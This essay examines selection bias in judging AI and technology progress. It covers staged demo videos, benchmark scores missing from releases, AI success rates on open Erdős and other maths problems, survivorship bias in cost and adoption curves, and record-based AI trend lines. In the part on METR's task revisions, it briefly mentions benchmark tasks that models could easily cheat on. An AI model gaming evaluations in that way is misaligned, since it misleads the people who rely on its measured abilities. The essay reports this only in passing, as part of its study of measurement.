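In 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving itself, with the caption "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, later testified about how his team made the video, as part of a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to a Reuters report on the transcript, published by Claims Journal as *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), the car used 3D mapping to follow a predetermined route. Drivers took control during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. Elluswamy testified that the video did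 not show what the system in production cars could do at the time.

The report doesn't give the number of runs, which matters because a team can film a clean run even if the car usually needs help. Suppose a route has 30 places where the car could go wrong, and the car handles each correctly 95% of the time. It would complete the route without help on 21% of runs. The team would need about five runs on average to film a clean one, and the driver would have to step in on about four trips out of five.

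Google's December 2023 video for its Gemini model appeared to show a live conversation, in which the model responded to speech and to objects on a table. In the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the company confirmed that it had instead given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts. Some prompts contained help that viewers could not see. In the video, Gemini seems to invent a geography game when someone puts a map in front of it, but the typed prompt had explained the rules and given examples of a right and a wrong answer.

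Google had published most of this itself on the day of the release. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on the company's developer blog, gave the prompts, including those for a trick in which the model follows a ball under three moving cups. Chen wrote that "it won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused the model. Google said in the video's description that it had shortened the responses, but viewers had to find the blog post to learn about the still images and the failures.

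The editing of the Gemini video, like the weak baselines in fluid simulation, changed what counted as a success. Knowing the number of takes would help viewers judge the cup trick, but not the geography game, where the model did an easier task than viewers thought.

Both companies argued that a demonstration is meant to show what is possible. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" (Fortune, 2023). This is a good answer if the claim is only that Gemini has done a task at least once, because it did work out from still photographs that someone was playing rock, paper, scissors.

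Elluswamy testified that the intent of the video was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said the Gemini video illustrated what products built with the model "could look like", according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). Both statements are predictions about future products. They may be good predictions, since engineers know their own systems well, but a forecaster who treats such a video as an observation is counting the company's forecast as data.

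### Scores that a release leaves out

When a company releases a language model, it normally publishes a table of scores on benchmarks it has chosen. *SLR-Eval* (2026) covers 39 releases by six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026, and lists 26 public coding benchmarks that appeared in at least one of them. If two models were equally good at coding and their scores on each benchmark differed only by chance, each would be expected to win on about 13 of the 26, so both companies could publish a long table in which their own model always came first.

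A missing score does not necessarily mean that a model did poorly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the releases of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. Several leading models already score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. Developers may also omit a benchmark because it is expensive to run or because the result would not suit their marketing, and readers cannot tell from a table of scores which reason applies.

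Independent testers can fill some of these gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in the collection, only one party had reported a result, and it was often an outside tester. The developer was the only source for 12.5% of pairs on general tests, 15.1% on tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), and 0.8% on safety tests.

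A score reported only once can't be compared with another, and when more than one organisation reports the same measurement, the scores often differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. Others could be due to different prompts or settings, but readers usually can't check. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers had supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, and the outsiders had supplied about 17% of them.

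None of this proves that developers hide bad scores. In one of the few direct tests, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated each model's general ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that leading developers report and once from ten that they don't. If companies were tuning their models to the reported benchmarks or choosing what to publish, the first estimate should have been higher. The paper found no statistically significant evidence that it was.

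This is some reassurance, though a comparison of 9 benchmarks with 10 could easily miss a moderate effect. A benchmark also counted as reported if any leading developer had published even one score on it, so a popular benchmark would have stayed in that group even if one company left out an embarrassing result. The test is therefore better at detecting tuning across a whole set of benchmarks than a bad score missing from one release.

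Companies can also leave out facts about the test itself. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it highlighted the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had agreed with its creators to keep the partnership secret until the release. It had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. The score may well have been fair, but readers who did not know about the arrangement could not ask whether it had affected the result.

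### What buyers should infer from silence

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers will reveal everything if buyers assume the worst about whatever sellers withhold. In theory, then, companies' selection of demonstrations and scores should not mislead anyone.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every seller knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assumed that sellers that published no score were average, they would value them at 50, so every seller above 50 would publish. The remaining sellers would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to publish. Buyers then learn every score, even if no law requires disclosure.

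The result depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a score. Suppose half of the sellers never ran the test and buyers can't tell which ones. A silent seller may then simply have no score to report, so buyers who reason perfectly will value it at about 41, and any seller whose score is below 41 does best to say nothing. AI developers are often in this position, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run. Developers can also have a good reason to withhold information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that they may hold back example questions from tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge because the examples could help an attacker.

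Real buyers also fail to reason as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions.

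Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders who withheld more had different beliefs from other senders about how receivers would react, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Withholding bad news was therefore sensible, because receivers didn't assume the worst. A marketing department could learn to do the same by watching how customers react to its releases.

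How strongly a score's absence from a release suggests a bad result depends on how much more likely the company is to omit a bad score than a good one. Suppose a forecaster thinks good and bad scores are equally likely, and expects the company to omit 10% of good scores and 70% of bad ones. A missing score then has a seven in eight chance of being bad. If the benchmark is an old one that companies now omit 80% of the time regardless of the result, a missing score is not evidence of a bad one.

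Companies can choose from 26 coding benchmarks, so most missing scores will be closer to the second case. A missing score is more informative when the company reported the same benchmark for its previous model and its rivals still report it, because cost and obsolescence are then less likely explanations. Forecasters can also look for an independent result and compare it with what they had guessed from the missing score, which gives them the kind of feedback that most receivers in the experiment needed.

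## AI and open mathematical problems when every attempt is counted

Unlike an edited video, a sound proof of an old conjecture settles whether an AI system can produce such a result. Epoch AI, the research group behind several mathematics tests, calls the AI results of mid-2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make major contributions to research in *About FrontierMath*. To estimate how often AI systems succeed, several projects have counted every attempt on a long list of open problems.

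### A success rate of one or two percent

Most of these projects used problems that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. In 2023, mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that lists more than a thousand Erdős problems and records which are still open. Attempting these problems became popular among AI users, who announced their solutions on social media.

The mathematician Terence Tao thought these announcements gave a skewed picture. In a post of 17 January 2026, he pointed out that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to report it, and that reports of failure are less likely to go viral (Tao, 2026). He put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". If a reader hears of every success but only one failure in twenty, the reporting ratio is 20, and a true rate of 1.5% looks like 23%.

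Tao based his estimate on *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record attempts by leading language models, whether or not they worked. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. "Solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers add labels such as "incorrect", "known" (the answer repeats a published result) and "technicality" (the answer fits the wording of the problem but not the intended question). Any success rate calculated from the database therefore depends on the reviews. It also depends on whether contributors submit failures as readily as successes.

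More than 600 Erdős problems are open, so a success rate of 1% to 2% still means roughly 6 to 12 solutions. Tao called the number of AI contributions impressively large, but said that they were overwhelmingly on the easier problems and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach.

### Seven hundred problems, five new answers

Google DeepMind had already run a more systematic test, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI research agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open in early December 2025. The paper reports how many answers remained after each stage.

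Aletheia includes an AI checker that reads each proof and rejects those it finds faulty. It passed 212 of the 700 answers. Human mathematicians then reviewed the 212, with specialists concentrating on the 27 most promising. They could not grade 12 answers, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 correct.

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose. Some problem statements contained slips, by Erdős or by the website, that made them too easy. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted an ambiguous technical term because nobody had given it the site's definitions. The other 13 answered the intended questions. Aletheia found published solutions to five of these, and the team later found earlier solutions to another three. The last five answers seemed to be new, but three settled only one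 part of a longer problem.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 200 graded answers | Share of 700 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to some reading of the problem | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Seemingly new answer to at least part of it | 5 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Seemingly new and complete answer | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A press office could have truthfully reported any of these eight percentages, although the largest is about 100 times the smallest. The right one depends on the question. A mathematician deciding whether to read an answer that passed Aletheia's checker needs a rate out of 200. A forecaster estimating how often the system solves an open problem needs a rate out of 700 that counts only new answers.

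The 0.7% figure could be too low or too high. Feng and colleagues did not have time to evaluate the answers to all 700 problems, so there may be good proofs among the 488 that the checker rejected. But they call their count of new solutions an upper bound. The count fell from nine to five as they and outside experts searched the literature, and they think it quite plausible that people had found all five solutions years before and never published them because they seemed unimportant.

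Two of the rediscovered answers were easy to overlook. A 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realising that it was an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bloom's site lists a problem as "open" if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched for a published solution and found none. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them years after they had actually been solved.

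Announced solutions have the same weakness. In January, Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for Erdős problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. By the end of the month, Feng and colleagues had listed it among the AI results that duplicated earlier literature, although Tao considered the proof rather different from earlier ones.

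Feng and colleagues followed Tao's advice to publish the full breakdown. They add that people who argue that AI is accelerating science tend to cite cases where it saved time and leave out the hours experts spend on wrong answers. In their own project, the graders handled about 15 answers for every one that correctly addressed the intended question, and about 40 for every one that seemed new. The team judged that none of the five new solutions deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

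### Sixty-eight problems fixed in advance

By August 2026, AI systems had solved much harder problems. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his site as a test of AI, described the solutions to three famous Erdős problems as a watershed. But the evidence still came mostly from announcements. Tao complained in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that developers often did not disclose how many attempts they had made, how much computing and human help they had used, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

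In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to avoid these faults and a fifth they identified, that nobody was comparing different models on the same problems. They fix the list of problems in advance and report every result, so failures can't go unreported. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. Because the problems are open, a model cannot simply repeat a complete published solution, though it may still combine known ideas.

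Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 of the 652 problems then open on his site. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Because people wrote or reviewed the Lean statements beforehand, a model can't succeed by answering an easier question, as Aletheia often did. But a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean, so the scores may understate mathematical ability.

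Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If these conjectures were a random sample from a large pool of equally hard ones, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 10%.

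The score excludes the most striking solution, GPT-6 Astra's disproof of a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, aged 18. The conjecture concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. It says that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The attempt cost $405 because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and the testers had assumed lower ones. They applied the $300 limit afterwards and did not count the result, although an announcement would surely have led with it.

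The researchers made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and reported these separately. Counting those attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. A company could have run the same experiments and announced five important results without mentioning the other 63 conjectures.

The 3% score is better understood as the share of these problems that GPT-6 Astra can solve within the budget. The repeated attempts show that it is not the chance of success on each try. The model succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts on the five conjectures it solved, including six out of six on one and four out of four on another. On 56 others, it failed in all 172 attempts. If each of those attempts had independently had a 3% chance, at least one success would have been almost certain (99.5%). More attempts do produce slightly more solutions, since the model solved two of the five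 conjectures in only one attempt in three, but the cost per solution rises steeply. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved.

Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier test, in which George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean. It settled nine, or 2.5%. The nine came from seven problems, because some were variants or parts of the same problem. Only four of the seven problems were solved beyond dispute. The set contained whatever the volunteers had happened to translate, easy or hard, so solving 2.5% of it is a very different achievement from solving 3% of Bloom's selection.

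### OpenAI's 372 results

Outsiders had to guess at the success rate behind some of OpenAI's earlier mathematical announcements. For one of them, the newsletter Understanding AI said the company had probably solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model and disclosed roughly how many problems the model had attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers formed 372 groups of results.

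The 372 results amount to 9.3% of the problems posed, but some are partial. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that they "either resolve or make substantial progress" on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's breakdown, in which 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 5.9% of the problems posed. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which makes little difference to the rate.

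OpenAI addressed the complaint about hidden failures by reporting the denominator, but it withheld much of the other information on Tao's list. It did not give researchers access to the model, and it published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the other results, readers cannot check whether the prompts contained useful hints, as Google's did in the Gemini video.

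Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average computing time cost $100 to $1,000 per result. But OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for one of the most important results, which showed that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the result needed far more computing. The 9.3% rate therefore combines cheap attempts with at least one that was probably expensive.

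They also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. At that rate, the 4,000 problems would have yielded 1,800 results, nearly five times as many as the company published. The lower rate does not mean that the model had got worse, because a success rate depends on which problems the testers pose, how much computing they allow and what they accept as a success. A company can raise the rate by leaving out hard problems.

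A rate near 9% is not a sign of weakness, because these problems, unlike exam questions, had no published solutions. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, which means that mathematicians solved roughly 0.7% of the remaining ones each year. At that pace, solving 5.9% of a list would take almost nine years. The comparison is loose because those conjectures were famous enough to appear on Wikipedia, while many of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were probably less well known.

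It is tempting to line up the counted rates as a record of progress:

| Test | Problems | What counted as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 listed as open | Seemingly new answer to at least part of the problem | 0.7% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | 68 chosen for difficulty and interest | Complete Lean proof or disproof for $300 or less | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 across mathematics | Full solution | 5.9% |
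| OpenAI, October 2026 | The same 4,000 | Full solution or substantial progress | 9.3% |

Models improved a great deal over these ten months, but the table does not measure by how much. Each team posed different problems, and Bloom had deliberately left out the easier ones that made up most of Aletheia's successes. Requiring a Lean proof is stricter than requiring a written one, and OpenAI's budget varied while the FrontierMath Erdős budget was fixed. OpenAI's October model scored 5.9% on the larger set, and a score of either 3% or zero on Bloom's 68 conjectures would have been consistent with that.

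### The hundred most-discussed problems

All of these rates come from teams that chose which problems to attempt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been solved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

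This method removes the bias that worried Tao in January. AI companies cannot add a problem to the list by solving it and announcing the result, and the 68 unsolved problems remain in the denominator. The analysis also tests the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than general proofs. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's release, at 78 of 372 results.

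The 32% figure shows how quickly well-known problems are being solved when everyone is trying, which is what a forecaster needs to predict how many more will be solved next year. It is not a success rate per attempt, because the analysis counts each problem once, even if several companies tried it many times, and regardless of how much computing they used. The figure also includes solutions by people who relied heavily on AI. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on a single attempt would learn more from FrontierMath Erdős.

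The choice of problems still affects the rate. Papers often mention a problem if it belongs to a large field or if other results depend on it. Both are true of the Riemann hypothesis, which many theorems assume. AI companies also have the most to gain from solving famous problems, so the rate for obscure ones could be quite different.

Timing could distort the comparison with earlier decades. A problem solved in 1995 had less time to be mentioned as an open problem than one that stayed open until 2026, so a ranking by total mentions would favour problems that stayed open longer. If the count includes papers written after a solution appeared, the burst of attention could also move recently solved problems up the list. But neither effect is likely to explain much of the increase, since 32 solutions in six months is 16 times the pace of the best earlier year.

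A ranking on a different principle also shows AI solving important problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two is more important. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October results included apparent proofs for 90 of these 500, or 18%, twice the company's overall rate. ProofAtlas lists some closely related problems separately, so one proof may account for several of the 90. Even so, the successes clearly extended beyond problems that nobody cared about, which had made up most of the successes in December 2025.

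### How long a measured rate lasts

Tao's estimate of one or two percent is close to the 1.9% of problems for which Aletheia correctly answered the intended question. The two projects used different models and reached similar figures, so there is no reason to think they measured badly. But both rates applied to that winter's models, and Tao had been careful to say that the median problem was "not yet" within reach. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's internal Claude models.

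FrontierMath Erdős gives the clearest evidence of how abruptly a rate can change, because every model faced the same problems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at two of the conjectures. The four other models tried each of the two once, and all eight attempts failed. A forecaster who had tested only those four models would have reported an accurate score of zero that no longer held for the next model.

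People and AI systems tend to solve the easier open problems first, so the remaining ones get harder. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, an online tracker, shows that the resolved share of the Erdős list has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the tracker's first snapshot. Suppose a model can solve only 35 of 700 open problems, and solves them all. Its success rate is 5%, but on a second run, against the remaining 665, its rate will be zero. A better model that can solve 20 of those will score only 3% and look worse than the old one. This is survivorship bias working against AI, because the problems left to test it on are those that earlier systems could not solve.

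A fixed list avoids this, but only while the solutions stay out of the training data. Once someone solves one of Bloom's 68 conjectures, later models may learn the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any conjecture whose solution appeared before a model's training ended and comparing all the models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, though each removal makes the list shorter and the scores less precise.

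Counting every attempt gives a more accurate estimate of what AI can do now, but that estimate does not predict what AI will do later. In January 2026, people who believed the announcements on social media overestimated what the models could do. By November, their impression was more accurate than a forecast that AI would keep solving one or two percent of problems, mostly easy ones.

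## Histories of technology that omit the failures

To forecast later years, people study how companies grew, costs fell and products spread in the past. These histories need records that span many years, and such records come mostly from companies and technologies that lasted.

### Why risk looks good among survivors

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell pointed out that the companies managers can observe and learn from are those that survived when many others did not, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of them. In such a sample, a risky practice can seem to improve results even if it made no difference across all the companies that tried it.

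Suppose 1,000 firms follow a cautious strategy and another 1,000 bet everything on one unproven product. Ten years later, their results are as follows:

| Strategy | Firms that started | Firms that survived | Value per survivor | Value per firm that started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1,000 | 950 | $2 million | $1.9 million |
| Bold | 1,000 | 200 | $8 million | $1.6 million |

The bold strategy produced 16% less value per firm than the cautious one, but its survivors were worth four times as much as the cautious survivors, and the 200 most valuable firms all used it. Someone who interviewed the founders of the top 50 would hear about boldness from all of them. An observer who noticed that cautious survivors outnumber bold ones, but didn't know how many firms had started, could easily conclude that few people try the bold strategy.

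Denrell argues that the same thing happens with practices that are unreliable, poorly informed or concentrated on one project, because they tend to spread results more widely and bankruptcy then hides the worst ones. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) reported that when Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also studied failures, they replied, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success!"

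Survivors are the right sample for some questions. The most valuable firm in the example is certain to be bold, so bold firms that did well are the right sample for forecasting its size. Forecasting what will happen to a particular start-up requires the last column.

### Cost and adoption curves

Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies by fitting each rule to the early years of each technology's data and forecasting the later years. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind, and the researchers concluded that technological progress is forecastable.

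The researchers used all the data they could find, but included only series with at least ten unbroken years of prices and production figures. This excluded, for example, a product that failed after four years. The requirement also biases the sample towards products with falling costs, because a product that stays expensive tends to lose its buyers, which ends its series early.

Nagy and colleagues hoped that any biases in so many datasets would be random rather than systematic. That is reasonable for measurement errors, which go in different directions, but every series was selected in the same way, because its technology survived. They also noticed that annual production rarely falls much in their database, as one would expect from a list of products that kept selling.

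In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) drew most of their data from the same database and used a simpler rule. If a product's price has fallen by an average of 10% a year over the past five years, they forecast that it will keep falling at that rate. They began with 66 technologies. Because they were interested in technologies that improve, they dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn.

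They state this choice openly, but it affects their test. They made each forecast as if they didn't know what came next, yet they used the complete series to decide which technologies to include. If a technology's price fell for five years and then climbed back, the study could omit it, along with an over-optimistic forecast.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, and the shortfall would probably have been larger without the selection. They also repeated the analysis many times with a random half of the 53 technologies and got similar results. This is good evidence that a few unusual technologies did not drive the findings, but it does not rule out selection bias, because all 53 had passed the same filters.

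Chemicals make up 39 of the 53, and much of the chemical data stops in 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book it comes from. The 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials for many of these products, so the data that stops in 1972 can't show how well the rule would have forecast through the crisis.

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how uncertain such forecasts are. In the basic version of their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

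τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from yearly shocks, which add up over time, and the second from error in the estimated trend. Neither term includes the chance that people stop making the product. This hardly matters for solar panels, which had a long record and a large industry in 2013, when Farmer and Lafond put the chance of a higher price in 2030 at about 5%. It matters a great deal for a new battery chemistry. If the battery has a 30% chance of lasting ten years on the market, the cost curve describes what happens in that 30% of cases.

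Adoption curves have the same weakness. Fisher–Pry analysis, one method that the National Academies describe, assumes that the ratio of a new product's market share to the old product's share grows by a constant factor each year. If the new product's share goes from 1% to 2% to 4% in successive years, the ratio roughly doubles each year, and the curve reaches half the market less than seven years after the first reading. The method assumes that the new product will replace the old one and estimates only when. 3D televisions sold in large numbers in the early 2010s, but manufacturers stopped making them within a few years.

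The sociologist Everett Rogers, who popularised adoption curves in his book *Diffusion of Innovations*, criticised his own field for a "pro-innovation bias". Researchers tended to assume that an innovation ought to spread, and mostly studied those that had spread, partly because a rejected product leaves little to study.

### Following every announced project

A better method is to list projects when developers announce them and then find out what happened to each. Two studies have done this, one of green hydrogen and one of carbon capture. Neither is among Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, although solar and wind power are.

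Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. Odenweller and Ueckerdt, in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects due to open in 2023 through successive editions of an International Energy Agency database. By 2021, developers had announced 4.3 gigawatts (GW) of capacity for 2023. The announced total fell to 2.6 GW in the next edition and 1.0 GW in the one after. Developers finished 0.3 GW on time, 7% of the capacity announced by 2021.

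The 7% figure overstates how much of the capacity on the 2021 list opened on time. Almost none of it did, with 86% delayed and 14% no longer in the database, so most of the 0.3 GW must have come from projects added to the 2023 schedule later. Even of the capacity that had a final investment decision or was under construction in 2022, only 8% opened on schedule.

A late project may still open, so these figures are better evidence about announced dates than about eventual success. Odenweller and Ueckerdt add that the pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates may have made 2022 and 2023 unusually bad. But *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a later count from the Austrian university IT:U, found an even lower rate, with developers delivering on time only 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW announced a year earlier, or 4%. Over the same period, the industry's capacity rose by more than 50% a year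 for five years. A forecaster who believed the announcements would have overestimated the capacity delivered on time by a factor of 25, but the missed dates did not mean that the industry was dying.

Carbon capture plants trap carbon dioxide before it reaches the air and store it underground. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) found that developers never built 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018. If they had built everything in the first big wave of plans, the world would be capturing about 0.27 billion tonnes a year instead of 0.04 billion.

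Kazlou and colleagues then applied different failure rates to the plans for 2030. The second rate in the table accounts for the wider range of industries in the newer plans, and the third comes from early nuclear power plans in the United States. The capacities are in billions of tonnes a year.

| Share of plans that fail | Capacity in 2030 under plans announced by 2022 | Capacity in 2030 if plans double by 2025 |
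|---|---|---|
| 88% (carbon capture, 1972–2018) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 76% (adjusted for industry) | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 45% (early US nuclear power) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| None | 0.34 | 0.6 |

For the plans announced by 2022, using one technology's history instead of another's nearly triples the forecast, which is how analogies with famous inventions mislead forecasters. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that complex, custom-built technologies such as carbon capture have had high failure rates, while solar and wind power, which factories produce in standard units, have not. Hydrogen partly resembles both, because factories can mass-produce the core of the machine that splits the water, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site. A forecaster who remembered only the successes would compare hydrogen with solar power and overlook the comparison with carbon capture.

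To set an upper limit on how fast carbon capture could grow after 2030, Kazlou and colleagues use technologies that succeeded, namely wind, solar and nuclear power. Successes are the right cases for that purpose, though they would be a poor basis for estimating how fast carbon capture is likely to grow. Only 10% of the climate scenarios the study examined stay within its limits.

### Trend lines through the best AI models

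Many forecasts of AI extend a line through record-setting models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. In March 2025, METR reported that the record time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models.

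A model that sets no record has no effect on such a line. Epoch AI's data also cover many of these other models, which makes it possible to compare the two groups:

| Month | Other models released | Their average score | Record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 109 | 126 |
| July 2024 | 6 | 124 | 130 |
| July 2025 | 4 | 143 | 148 |
| July 2026 | 12 | 155 | 162 |

In July 2026, the average new model was almost eight points below the record, or more than six months of progress at the recent rate. Individual companies can be further behind. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 133 when the record was 145, a gap of about ten months.

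The records are therefore a poor guide to the level of an ordinary model, but they do not exaggerate the speed of progress here. Over the three years, the record rose by 36 points and the average by 46. Part of the difference comes from a change in the mix of models, because small ones made up most of the 2023 group. Coverage of smaller models is also patchier, according to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. But records can stay flat while other models improve. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year from March 2023, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record run. The model that overtook it scored only 0.3 points more, so a line through that year's records would have been nearly flat.

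Like more tries, more models can raise the record even if the models are no better on average. The scores of the July 2026 models have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If that spread is typical, going from 10 independent models to 100 would raise the expected best score by about 5 points, a small part of the 36-point rise.

### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could easily cheat on (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A five-hour horizon would grow to about 23 hours in a year at the old rate and about 35 at the new one.

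The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. This made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating them without rigid selection rules. It also re-estimated only 14 of the original 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others were too far below the record to affect the trend.

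The revision does not confirm that AI progress sped up in 2024, because the old and new task sets share most of their tasks and the new doubling time is within the old margin of error, though only just. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated it as confirmation. The faster rate may still be closer to the truth, because the new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and so measures the strongest models better. Later models also improved faster than either rate implied. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later.

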